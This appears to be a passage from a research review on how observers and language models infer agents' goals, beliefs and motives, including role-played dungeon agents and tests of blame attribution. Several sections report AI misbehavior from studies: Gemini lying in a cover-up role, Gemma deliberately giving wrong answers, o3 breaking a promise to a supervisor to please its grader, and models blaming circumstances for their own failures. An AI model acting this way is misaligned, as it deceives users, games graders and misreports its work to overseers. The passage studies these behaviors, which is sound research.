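Gelpí and colleagues also tested LAIP on 300 questions from MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching for objects in an apartment. With GPT-4, LAIP identified the person's goal 67.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. Its accuracy was highest, at 80.4%, when the person had just updated a belief, as the agent does in the third room. When the person still held a false belief, its accuracy was only 46.6%, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4 alone and 76.7% for people. LAIP's success with the closed restaurant therefore does not extend to every case in which an agent is mistaken.

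### Agents who are ignorant or give in to temptation

BToM and LAIP explain a detour by what the agent believed. Some detours come instead from short-sightedness, as with the guests who forget about the walk home. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a model that allows for both explanations at once.

Their agents choose between donut stores, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. An agent may be wrong about what is open. It may also value a reward less the longer it has to wait, by the factor

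1 / (1 + kd)

where d is the delay and k sets how strong the effect is. This rule, called hyperbolic discounting, can make people abandon their own plans. Suppose k is 1 and delays are in minutes. A donut is worth 6 and is three minutes away. A meal at the cafe is worth 10 and is four minutes away on the road past the donut store. At the start, the donut counts for 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal for 10/5 = 2, so the agent sets off for the cafe. At the donut store, the donut counts for 6 and the meal, a minute further on, for only 10/2 = 5. The agent goes in and eats a donut.

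Evans and colleagues call an agent naive if it doesn't foresee this change, and sophisticated if it does. A sophisticated agent might take a five-minute road that avoids the donut store, because the meal still counts for 10/6 = 1.67 at the start. An observer who assumes good planning would struggle to explain either walk, because the naive agent passes up the shortest way to a donut and then eats one, while the sophisticated agent takes the long way to the cafe for no visible reason.

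If the long way leads past a closed noodle shop, it also has an innocent explanation, which is that the agent wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. The model keeps both explanations and gives each a probability. The walk suggests a strong liking for noodles if the agent probably thought the shop was open, but is no evidence either way if the agent knew it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate information and had seen it choose the cafe before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for the naive walk and avoiding temptation as the best for the sophisticated one. In the second, 71 people saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation,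 and the model also rated these explanations higher.

The donut example shows why temptation is a less likely explanation when the observer knows nothing else about the agent. If a donut is worth 6, the naive walk requires a cafe meal worth between 7.5 and 12. The agent would never have set off for a meal worth less than that, and would have resisted the donut if the meal were worth more. A simple preference for the second donut store over the first fits a much wider range of values.

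In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent eat donuts twice and go to the cafe once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people thought so. The model's figure is a degree of confidence, while the other is a share of people. With 50 people, 54% is also hard to distinguish from an even split. The result is still evidence that people don't simply count choices, because counting would favor donuts two to one.

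An observer can wrongly call the donuts a temptation, and the restaurant task does not test for this error. The label implies that the agent really wants the cafe, and someone who just likes donuts may object. Evans and colleagues used human judgments as their standard and say that the field needs alternatives.

### Building the agent model automatically

Writing a model such as BToM by hand takes work for every new situation. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, use a language model to write it instead. Their system, LIRAS, turns a description of the scene into a small program that specifies the possible actions, what the agent can see and which goals it might have. It also converts each picture into a list of what is in every square. A planner then uses the program to calculate how likely each move is under each possible goal, and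 Bayes' rule is used to infer the goal from the agent's moves. LAIP gets the likelihood of each move from the language model directly.

LIRAS could take the original food-truck animations as input, so its results can be compared directly with people's. Its correlation with their ratings was .75 for desires and .80 for beliefs. Without LIRAS, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored .45 and .52, and GPT-4o scored .15 and −.03. LIRAS used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model that scored .23 and .01 on its own.

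Misreading the pictures may explain some of these failures, but the correlations were still only .19 and .03 when Ying and colleagues gave Gemini the finished program and asked it to estimate the answers without the Bayesian calculation. On puzzles where an agent collects keys to reach a gem, o3 did about as well as LIRAS on most versions, so its difficulty with the food trucks was not a general inability to infer goals. o3 did worse than LIRAS when a rule change let one key open several doors, which gave the agent options it would not normally have.

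Similar methods have since appeared for stories and robots. *PDDL-MIND*, the system in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), translates a story into a formal planning problem and checks the translation. With GPT-4o, it answered 88.3% of MMToM-QA questions correctly, and 77.4% without the check. These scores include questions about beliefs, so they are not comparable with LAIP's 67.5% on goal questions. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot helping someone build a structure uses steps much like LAIP's. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible goal, and the robot compares these predictions with what the person did.

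A system can also learn from past walks instead of language. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians choosing among 24 places. All the places are open, but some pedestrians believe that certain ones are closed and avoid them. A neural network receives ten of a pedestrian's earlier walks, five recent ones and the start of the current one. It estimates what the pedestrian likes and which places they think are open, then uses those estimates and the current path to predict where they are going.

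The main clue that a pedestrian holds a false belief is that they no longer visit a place they used to visit. This works in the simulation because a pedestrian's tastes never change, but a real person could have simply grown tired of the place. Doering and colleagues also had to train the network on the pedestrians' actual beliefs, which nobody can supply for real people.

Because the network predicts the destination from its own estimates, a researcher can check it by changing one estimate and seeing how the prediction changes. Raising the estimated liking for one kind of place shifted the predicted destinations toward such places. Marking a place as believed closed made it a less likely predicted destination, although Doering and colleagues describe this effect as complex.

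### How newer models do on related tasks

No one appears to have published a rerun of the restaurant task with 2026 models. The closest match is *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models could identify an agent's goal from a list of actions, with an average of 14 possible goals to choose from. The table shows how often the true goal was among those the model ranked first. The landmark method is a conventional program that counts how many of each goal's required steps have already occurred.

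| System | 10% of actions seen | All actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o made little use of either the closed restaurant or the extra evidence. Its score stayed flat, although it improved somewhat by naming fewer goals as it saw more actions. The newer models did much better, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, came close to the conventional program. GPT-5.4 might have done even better if the prompt had let it write the explanation before the scores.

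Newer models are also better at planning, the part of the work that LAIP gives to the language model. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning problems, while the best conventional planner solved 234. A model that can find the best route to a goal should be able to predict which moves that goal makes likely. GPT-4o's results on the restaurant task are therefore a poor guide to how current models would do, with or without LAIP.

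Neither of these tests includes an agent that sets out under a false belief. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to everyday life by having language models act out scenes in which one character has an assigned motive. For example, a helpful colleague may be sincere or may be undermining the user. Some of the 12 models tested were nearly perfect when they read the scenes directly. When the models had only the user's first message about the events, none was right more than 81% of the time, while the majority vote of ten people was right 88% of the time. But both possible answers are always motives, so a model never has to conclude that the character had no other choice.

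## Language-model agents given secret motives and moral codes

In most of the tests so far, a planner produced the agent's behavior by pursuing a reward the designers had set. When a language model plays the agent, the designers describe the motive in a prompt instead. A prompt can specify things that are hard to write as a reward, such as cruelty or respect for the law, but the model may not act on them. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, compared how well an observer can infer two parts of such a description, the agent's motivation and its beliefs about right and wrong.

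### Thirty-six characters in a dungeon

Starace and Soule used Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model Meta released in 2024. In each prompt, they told it to play a Dungeons & Dragons character with one of four motives: Wealth (take anything valuable, whatever the danger), Safety (protect yourself), Wanderlust (explore as much as possible) or Speed (use as few turns as possible).

The prompt also assigned one of the game's nine moral "alignments". An alignment combines an attitude to other people (good, neutral or evil) with an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic). A Lawful Good character helps people and respects the rules, while a Chaotic Evil one does neither. A True Neutral character is neutral on both. The four motives and nine alignments make 36 profiles.

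Each agent had to find its way through a text-based dungeon of 100 rooms. Some rooms held an object that the agent could take or leave, and it earned points for staying in character. For example, a Wealth agent earned 10 points for taking a heavy golden idol, while a Speed agent earned 10 for leaving it. Far more rooms, 81%, presented a moral dilemma, such as an offer of power from a corrupt official. The agent could engage with the situation, disrupt it or ignore it. It also asked a question about the room before acting.

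Starace and Soule started with 17,400 episodes and removed those that came from early versions of the dungeon, were incomplete or were too short, which left 10,338. They then trained two neural networks on records of the rooms, the agent's actions and its questions, one to identify the agent's motive and the other to identify its alignment. The final test used 1,559 episodes that neither network had trained on.

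### Motives were easy to recover and morals were not

The networks identified the motive 98% to 100% of the time. They identified the alignment 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

Because guessing is easier with four options than with nine, Starace and Soule also measured how much each network's answers reduced uncertainty. The measure is called mutual information:

I(Y; Ŷ) = H(Y) − H(Y | Ŷ)

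Y is the true label and Ŷ is the network's answer. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, before seeing the answer, and H(Y | Ŷ) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Four equally likely motives carry 2 bits of uncertainty because two yes-or-no questions can identify one. Nine alignments carry 3.17 bits. The motive network removed 1.95 of its 2 bits, or 97%. The alignment network removed 0.52 of its 3.17 bits, or 16.3%, about half as much as one well-chosen yes-or-no question would.

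The 16.3% is a minimum for how much the behavior reveals about an agent's morals, since a better network might find more. An older type of network, the LSTM, leveled off at about 24% accuracy. When Starace and Soule gave the LSTM more evidence by raising the share of rooms with dilemmas from 30% to 81%, its accuracy rose only from 19.2% to 23.0%. Adding the agents' questions made no further difference.

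The table shows how often the better network recognized each alignment.

| | Good | Neutral | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 35.9% | 23.2% | 41.6% |
| Neutral | 25.6% | 33.9% | 28.0% |
| Chaotic | 30.0% | 28.1% | 59.4% |

Starace and Soule attribute the high scores for evil to how few characters betray or exploit people. Helping is more ambiguous, because a character may help out of kindness or duty, or to keep things in balance. The network tended to label unclear cases True Neutral. That alignment made up 11% of the test episodes but 16% of the network's answers, and only 23% of those answers were right. Many of the mistakes came from neighboring alignments, with the network labeling 22% of Chaotic Neutral agents and 21% of Lawful Neutral agents as True Neutral.

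The near-perfect score for motives does not show that the network can tell a motive from a constraint, because every agent was free to take or leave each object. Starace and Soule had also designed the objects to separate these four motives. If some Wealth agents had been too weak to lift the idol, leaving it behind would not have been good evidence of a different motive.

### Whether the agents followed their prompts

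The labels record what each prompt asked for, which may differ from what the agent did. In one episode, a prison warden offered a Chaotic Evil agent with the Speed motive a job as his deputy, with power over helpless prisoners. The agent reported the abuse to higher authorities and explained that the prisoners' sobs sounded urgent. The scoring system gave this action 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the profile.

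Starace and Soule used the same scoring system to filter their data, saving only episodes in which the agent earned at least 70% of the points available. This should remove agents that ignored their prompts entirely. But an agent that earned 7 points out of 10 at every dilemma would pass without ever choosing the action that best fitted its profile. The same action sometimes earns equal points under similar alignments, so an agent could also pass while fitting another alignment just as well as its own. A stricter filter would score each episode against all nine alignments and keep it only if the assigned one scored highest.

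Because Starace and Soule never saved the low-scoring episodes that the filter removed, we also can't tell how often the prompts failed. If the model resisted evil roles more than good ones, the saved evil episodes would be unusually clear examples. Suppose a model plays an evil character convincingly in 40% of its attempts and holds back in the rest. A network that recognizes only convincing evil would score 100% on the saved evil episodes but 40% on all the attempts.

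### Safety training as a constraint nobody planted

Starace and Soule report that evil agents often stopped short of the cruelest option. They think the likely reason is that developers train models such as Llama to avoid causing harm. If so, the training acts as a constraint by making some actions that would serve the prompted motive less likely. Unlike a wall in a gridworld, this constraint was not part of the design, and nobody knows exactly which actions it rules out.

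Evil agents might have been easy to spot because the network had learned to recognize a model resisting its role. Starace and Soule give three reasons to doubt this. The network that identified motives did as well on evil agents as on the others, which suggests that their behavior was not badly distorted. Accuracy varied between the three evil alignments, whereas a general resistance to evil should affect them all. And the filter should have removed episodes in which the model resisted.

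These reasons are weak. Picking up an idol isn't cruel, so safety training could change the moral choices without changing the ones that reveal motives. It could also affect some kinds of evil more than others. And the filter approved an evil agent that reported abuse. Starace and Soule accept that they have not ruled out the explanation, and suggest repeating the study with models that have had little safety training.

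Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, found a similar reluctance in larger models. They had a range of leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and scored how well each model stayed in character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for good characters with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The biggest drop was between flawed good characters and egoists, so the effect may extend to ordinary selfishness. When a role called for subtle manipulation, models often produced open aggression instead. Safety training would explain this pattern, but the study compared scores across characters, not between models with and without that training. Language models also did the scoring, and their own training may have influenced it.

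A network trained on one model's agents can identify the evil ones accurately even when safety training restrains them, because it learns how restrained evil agents behave in that model. Suppose evil agents would choose the cruel option in 80% of dilemmas and good ones in 5%, and safety training blocks half of all cruel choices. Evil agents are then cruel 40% of the time and good ones 2.5%, which is still an easy difference to detect. If another model's training blocked 95% of cruel choices, its evil agents would be cruel only 4% of the time, and a network trained on the first model would probably label them good.

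### The same networks on other models

Starace and Soule did test their networks on agents played by three other models, without retraining them.

| Model playing the agents | Alignment correct | Motive correct | Average words per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.0% | 100% | 14.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 60% | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 59% | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.4% | 64% | 40.5 |

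They say alignment accuracy fell to chance on all three, but the figure for Mistral is nearly twice the 11% expected from guessing. Motive accuracy fell unevenly. The network still recognized at least 98% of Wealth agents but no more than 21% of Safety agents.

With Llama 3.3-70B, the network labeled 99% of the agents Lawful Good. Starace and Soule's explanation is that the larger model's long questions were too unlike the ones the network had trained on. Safety training does not seem to have kept the model from playing other alignments. When another language model judged a small sample of the agents' choices without knowing which model had made them, it rated Llama 3.3-70B among the most faithful to its assigned alignments. The networks had therefore learned, at least in part, how one model writes when it plays a given character. Networks retrained on each model might do much better, but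 Starace and Soule didn't test this. All four models had safety training, so the comparison can't show how agents without it would behave.

### The character's motive and the model's motive

A model that follows its prompt perfectly may still not have the motive described in it. The dungeon prompt said that Llama was playing a character and should stay true to the profile. A theft is evidence that the character is greedy, but it may show only that the model follows instructions. This does not matter when testing how well a system infers a character's motives. But Starace and Soule also want to know how well monitoring could reveal the values of AI systems in real use, and for that purpose the label may describe the character rather than the model. The same doubt arises when a prompted model stands in for a human user.

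*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why a language model's own goals are hard to establish. Someone who knows two of the three things, an agent's desires, beliefs and actions, can often work out the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants things like food and safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the desires and the beliefs are uncertain, and the beliefs can change with the prompt.

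In one of their examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the role of a secret service agent covering up a security breach. When the President asked about the breach, Gemini wrote a reassuring lie and, as in a novel, described its own rigid posture and steady voice. It may have been writing a scene about a liar rather than trying to mislead anyone. When Smith and colleagues showed Gemini prompts from the same benchmark and asked who had probably written them, it often named AI safety researchers.

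A different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini was then hard to talk out of the claim, but not when the prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the first prompt changed what the model believed about itself. If they are right, a one-word difference between prompts can determine whether a model holds a false belief or only pretends to.

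Another of their examples shows how an observer might mistake a constraint for a motive. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Models normally refuse such requests, but the demand for one letter leaves no room to refuse. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like an attempt to deceive the user, but it then added that it had done so deliberately, which would defeat the purpose of deceiving them. Smith and colleagues think it was probably trying to reconcile refusing with following the instruction.

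### Giving a model opposed beliefs

One way around these problems is to find a situation that makes two possible motives lead to different actions, as the roadworks did for the walker who avoided the lawn. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this for models trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores each answer and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Such a model may come to pursue high scores instead of what its users or developers want. The two motives produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what people want, so ordinary tests can't separate them.

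Højmark and colleagues separate them by changing what the model believes:

1. They describe two imaginary worlds. In one, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
2. A language model turns each description into about 9,200 documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents say what the grader and the users want, but never show an AI acting on it.
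3. They train one copy of the model on each set of documents.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often they use comprehensions.

In symbols,

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

where R is the share of answers that use comprehensions. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap and one that follows users has a negative gap. A model that simply likes comprehensions uses them equally often in both worlds, so its gap is zero.

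An earlier version of the method failed because it changed only one belief at a time. Højmark and colleagues had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want to follow the law and used comprehensions, so the researchers couldn't tell which authority it was following. Stating both authorities' preferences, and making them conflict, prevents this inference.

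To check the method against known motives, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to the training, since the original model already favored the grader and this version had learned its role least well. This explanation is plausible, and it means that training a model to have a motive, like prompting it, does not guarantee that the model is labeled with the right motive.

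They then applied the method to OpenAI's o3 at several points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could not finish its work without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
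|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% suggests that the late version kept its promises largely because it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who saw only the 9% might conclude that it valued keeping its word. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result. On programming style, the model's preference for the grader over other authorities also grew during training. Its preferences among the other authorities changed much less, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to everything in the documents.

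Smith and colleagues warn that training on documents does not always produce the intended belief, especially if the belief is implausible, and that researchers have to check whether the model holds it. This makes a small gap hard to interpret. The model may not care about the grader, or it may have failed to recall the documents' contents, a failure Højmark and colleagues found was common in some tasks. A gap of 78 points is much harder to dismiss, because the documents must have had some effect to produce it. But the training might also have changed the model in other ways, which Højmark and colleagues did not test for broadly. Their method also can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. The evidence that the tendency grows with training comes from a single run.

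### Learning wishes but not closures

In Doering and colleagues' study, a program sets the simulated pedestrians' tastes and beliefs and chooses their destinations accordingly, so role-play is not a concern. The neural network that observed them still learned much less about their constraints (the places they wrongly believed were closed) than about their tastes.

The network's estimates of what each pedestrian liked came close to the truth. Doering and colleagues measured how well it identified closures with the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a system finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The network scored 33.3%, and it was right about 76.1% of all places, open or closed. Because no pedestrian thought more than five of the 24 places were closed, a program that always answered "open" would have been right at least 79% of the time, though it would have found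 no closures. The network's overall accuracy was lower partly because its training put extra weight on finding closures.

The network also made little use of closures when it predicted where someone was going. Doering and colleagues edited its estimates halfway through a walk. When they changed the estimate so that the pedestrian preferred a different kind of place, the predicted probability of such places rose by 15 or 34 percentage points, depending on how they made the edit. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as believed closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 points for pedestrians the network had not trained on. The simulated pedestrians never choose a place they believe is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. The first half of the walk, which already pointed toward the destination, may have outweighed the edit.

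A version of the network that didn't estimate beliefs predicted destinations about as well as the full one, to within a percentage point. Training a system to predict behavior therefore did little to teach it about these constraints, which were rare and often didn't affect where a pedestrian went. The network got better at finding closures when Doering and colleagues made them more common.

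## Tests of blame in which no cause is known to be true

Doering and colleagues could count the closures their network missed because a program had decided which places each pedestrian believed were closed. Most tests of how language models assign blame have no such record. Researchers describe a failure to the model, ask what caused it, and change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the person who failed. If the answer changes, the model is inconsistent, but neither answer can be marked wrong because nobody decided what caused the failure.

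### One failure from two points of view

People blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character, a pattern psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language models for it with 200 short records of AI agents failing at tasks. In half of the records, an agent works for a human user, and in the other half, one agent carries out another's plan. GPT-5.1 wrote the records, with instructions to leave the cause open to debate. In one, an agent asked to "clean up the code" deletes 12 lines. The failure could be blamed on a vague request or on the agent for not asking what it meant.

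Each model read every record twice. One prompt said the model had done the work itself, and the other said it was reviewing another agent's work. Both times the model had to choose between an internal cause (the agent's own fault) and an external one, such as poor instructions. The table shows the number of records out of 100 in each half. In the remaining records, the model chose an external cause both times.

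| Model | Human user: agent at fault both times | Human user: at fault only as reviewer | Human user: at fault only as actor | Two agents: agent at fault both times | Two agents: at fault only as reviewer | Two agents: at fault only as actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 5 | 1 | 42 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 72 | 22 | 1 | 33 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 17 | 1 | 32 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 31 | 8 |
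| Qwen3-4B | 51 | 29 | 4 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 74 | 18 | 3 | 28 | 25 | 4 |

A model that answered carelessly would switch about equally often in both directions, but all six models switched more often in the direction that excused their own work. GPT-5.1 did so 5 times against 1 in one comparison, which could be chance, and 23 times against 3 in another, which is very unlikely to be chance. Li and colleagues report that the asymmetry appears in over 20% of cases for most models. It exceeds 20% for all six models when two agents work together, but for only two when the agent works for a human.

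If each record had a single true cause, every switch would include at least one wrong answer. GPT-5 switched on 33 of the two-agent records, so at least 33 of its 200 answers would be wrong. A model that never switched could be right every time or wrong every time.

The number of switches also doesn't measure how much the change of role shifted a model's estimate. A model that gives the agent's fault a 52% probability as reviewer and 48% as actor counts as switching, although its estimate barely changed. In the records with a human user, GPT-5.1 also wrote the two prompts, one for a helpful assistant and one for a quality reviewer. Some of the shift may be reasonable, because a quality reviewer's job is to find what the agent could have done better, which is slightly different from finding what caused the failure.

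GPT-5.1 blamed the agent both times in 94 of the 100 records with a human user. Li and colleagues call this an imbalance that deserves further study, and describe other models with similar results as siding with the user. But blaming the agent may be correct. In their instructions, they asked for users who leave out something that would seem obvious to a human, and an assistant that misses the obvious is arguably at fault. All 94 verdicts could be right if the agent was to blame in 94 records, but at least 44 would be wrong if it was to blame in only 50.

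### Training on failures with a known cause

To train a model out of the asymmetry, Li and colleagues needed failures with a known cause. They had a small language model answer questions about financial data (the FinQA dataset) or databases (the Spider dataset) in two stages, first fetching evidence and then working out the answer. A program compared the fetched evidence with what the question required. If something was missing, the failure counted as external, because the second stage could not have solved the problem. If all the evidence was there and the answer was still wrong, the failure counted as internal. Missing evidence constrains the second stage just as the last train constrains the party guest.

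Their method, ReTAS, then trains a model in three steps:

1. GPT-5.1 writes out two lines of reasoning for each case, one from a defensive agent and one from a critical reviewer. Each begins with a biased reaction, checks it against the evidence and ends with the correct label.
2. A small model, Qwen3-4B, learns to imitate this reasoning.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for using the format, for giving the correct label and for answering the original question correctly, with weights of 1, 2 and 4.

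The table compares ReTAS with the same small model before training. "Self-excusing switches" are cases where the model blamed circumstances when it played the actor but blamed the agent when it played the reviewer.

| Method | FinQA: correct labels | FinQA: self-excusing switches | Spider: correct labels | Spider: self-excusing switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, both roles | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
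| Untrained, told to use the three-part reasoning | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

Because the causes are known, the columns of correct labels measure error as well as inconsistency. These columns make the FinQA result convincing and the Spider result much less so. The small model had answered correctly in 672 of Spider's 1,034 evaluation cases, and these cases had their own label. A program that always chose that label would be right 65% of the time and would never switch. The Spider result is still weak when only failures are counted, since always blaming the agent would then be right 77% of the time. On FinQA, the best fixed answer is right in 42% of all cases and 64% of failures, and ReTAS beats it on both measures.

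Li and colleagues also tried the FinQA version of ReTAS on their ambiguous records. When two agents worked together, self-excusing switches fell from 29% for Qwen3-4B without the training to 11% for ReTAS, which is a real gain in consistency. When there was a human user, ReTAS also blamed the agent less often than the other models did, and Li and colleagues conclude that it was following the evidence instead of favoring the user. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the records were written so that the evidence would not settle who was at fault.

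### The same outcome under another name

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, kept the outcome the same and changed who experienced it. Their 140,000 prompts describe people succeeding or failing in ten areas of life, for example by winning a national mathematics competition. The names and descriptions indicate the person's gender, nationality, race or religion. The model chooses between four explanations: effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. Its preference for internal explanations is

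d = (p(effort) + p(ability)) − (p(difficulty) + p(luck))

where each p is the probability the model gives to that explanation. Suppose a model explains a woman's win as 30% effort, 20% ability, 20% an easy task and 30% luck, so that d is 0. If it explains the same win by a man as 40%, 30%, 10% and 20%, d is 0.4, and only the name can account for the difference.

Raj and colleagues found such differences in all three models they tested: Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They summarize the pattern as less credit and more blame for marginalized groups, but their results are more mixed. For example, the models gave more internal explanations for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups, and they often gave internal explanations for failures by French and German people.

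Raj and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct explanation to compare these answers with. Someone could defend a difference between groups by pointing out that some groups face more obstacles, so a name carries a little information about the situation. Judging an individual that way may still be unfair, but that is a separate objection from inaccuracy. The four options also leave out many constraints. In Raj and colleagues' own example, Mary wins no prize in a mathematics competition because she never entered it.

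A stronger conclusion is possible from the part of the study in which the models explained the results of two people who did the same task and both succeeded or both failed. A second failure is evidence that the task was hard. For example, if half of all exams are hard, and everyone fails the hard ones while 20% of people fail the easy ones, one failure raises the probability of a hard exam from 50% to 83%, and two raise it to 96%. The models should therefore have moved toward external explanations, but all three moved toward internal ones. By the same reasoning, two successes suggest an easy task. Only Qwen moved in that direction, and Raj and colleagues count this against it because it gives people less credit. This reasoning assumes that the two people's abilities are unrelated. If both came from the same badly taught class, their failures could share an internal cause.

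### Blame for a box that stayed on the ground

In Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues' *Actual or counterfactual?*, ten language models assigned blame or credit to two contestants who had tried to lift a box together. The prompts gave each contestant's strength (the most force they could produce) and effort (the share of that strength they used). Each contestant's force was their strength multiplied by their effort, and the lift succeeded if the combined force was at least the weight of the box.

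Strength is a constraint here, since a weak contestant may try as hard as possible and still contribute little. Suppose the box weighs 10. Contestant A has a strength of 4 and uses all of it, while contestant B has a strength of 10 and uses half. Their combined force is 9, so the lift fails. The table shows how responsible each contestant is under four accounts of blame. Each account uses its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

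| Basis for blame | Contestant A | Contestant B |
|---|---|---|
| Force: how far below the maximum of 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Effort: how much they held back | 0 | 0.50 |
| Counterfactual: who could have changed the result by trying harder | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Average of effort and counterfactual | 0.05 | 0.71 |

Only the first account blames A more than B. For the third account, Xiang and colleagues consider every higher level of effort each contestant could have made, in steps of one percentage point. A had no higher levels left, while B had 50, of which 41 would have lifted the box, so B had an 82% chance of changing the result. They then average each contestant's own chance of changing the result with the chance that the partner could not have changed it.

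In earlier experiments, people's judgments fitted the last account best, but force was the best overall fit for seven of the ten language models. The difference appeared mainly in failed lifts, where GPT-4's blame ratings correlated at .71 with the force account and .34 with the average of effort and counterfactual. For successful lifts the correlations were .82 and .79, so those trials hardly distinguish the accounts. GPT-3.5 and the smaller of two Qwen models gave more blame to contestants who had applied more force, and may have treated the scale as a measure of credit. The newest model in the study dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

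Whether A deserves blame for being weak is a moral question, so relying on force to judge blame is not an error in the way that misreading a motive is. Xiang and colleagues compare the models with people because no other standard is available. But in the prompts, A could not have lifted the box by trying harder, so a model that said A could have would be wrong.

### People's judgments as the standard

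Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, come close to planting a cause. For each character in some of their stories, they decided whether the person acted on purpose, acted freely, foresaw the harm, could have prevented it and had a duty to do so. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The leader chooses the one where workers are cleaning, and both the leader and the soldier who carries out the order know the workers are there. A language model then rates each character's responsibility and the blame they deserve as none, low, medium or high.

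Yu and colleagues, however, scored models by their agreement with two psychologists, and kept only the questions on which the two agreed. The 32 models they tested agreed with the psychologists to some extent, and larger models did so more often. A model that assigns the soldier more blame than the psychologists did may have missed the soldier's orders, which would be a mistake about a constraint, or it may have taken the orders into account and only judged obedience more harshly.

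Yu and colleagues did use their planted settings to train simple classifiers to read the settings from the models' internal activity, which worked for some of the settings. Changing that activity in the direction associated with a setting moved the models' judgments the way theories of human blame predict. This is evidence that the models represent such facts and that the facts can affect their answers, but not that the models use the facts correctly in a given story.

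Models can also agree with people about a verdict while disagreeing about motives. In Wu and Dreher's *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), five models judged a doctor who either reported billing fraud or kept quiet. Most reproduced the broad pattern in people's ratings of the doctor's character. But learning that the doctor had reported the fraud raised the models' ratings of the doctor's wish to help others by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, and left people's ratings unchanged. It also raised people's ratings of the doctor's wish to harm a colleague by 0.66 points. No model's rating rose that much, and three models' ratings fell. Because the doctor is fictional and has no assigned motive, Wu and Dreher cannot tell whether the models are too charitable or people are too suspicious.

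### How much of an assigned essay reflects the writer

Behavior can be informative even when it is known to be constrained. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of prompts to measure 30 biases, including the fundamental attribution error. GPT-4o scored 0.18 for that error, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score depends on how far the answers to the two prompts differ, so interpreting it as error requires knowing how far they should differ.

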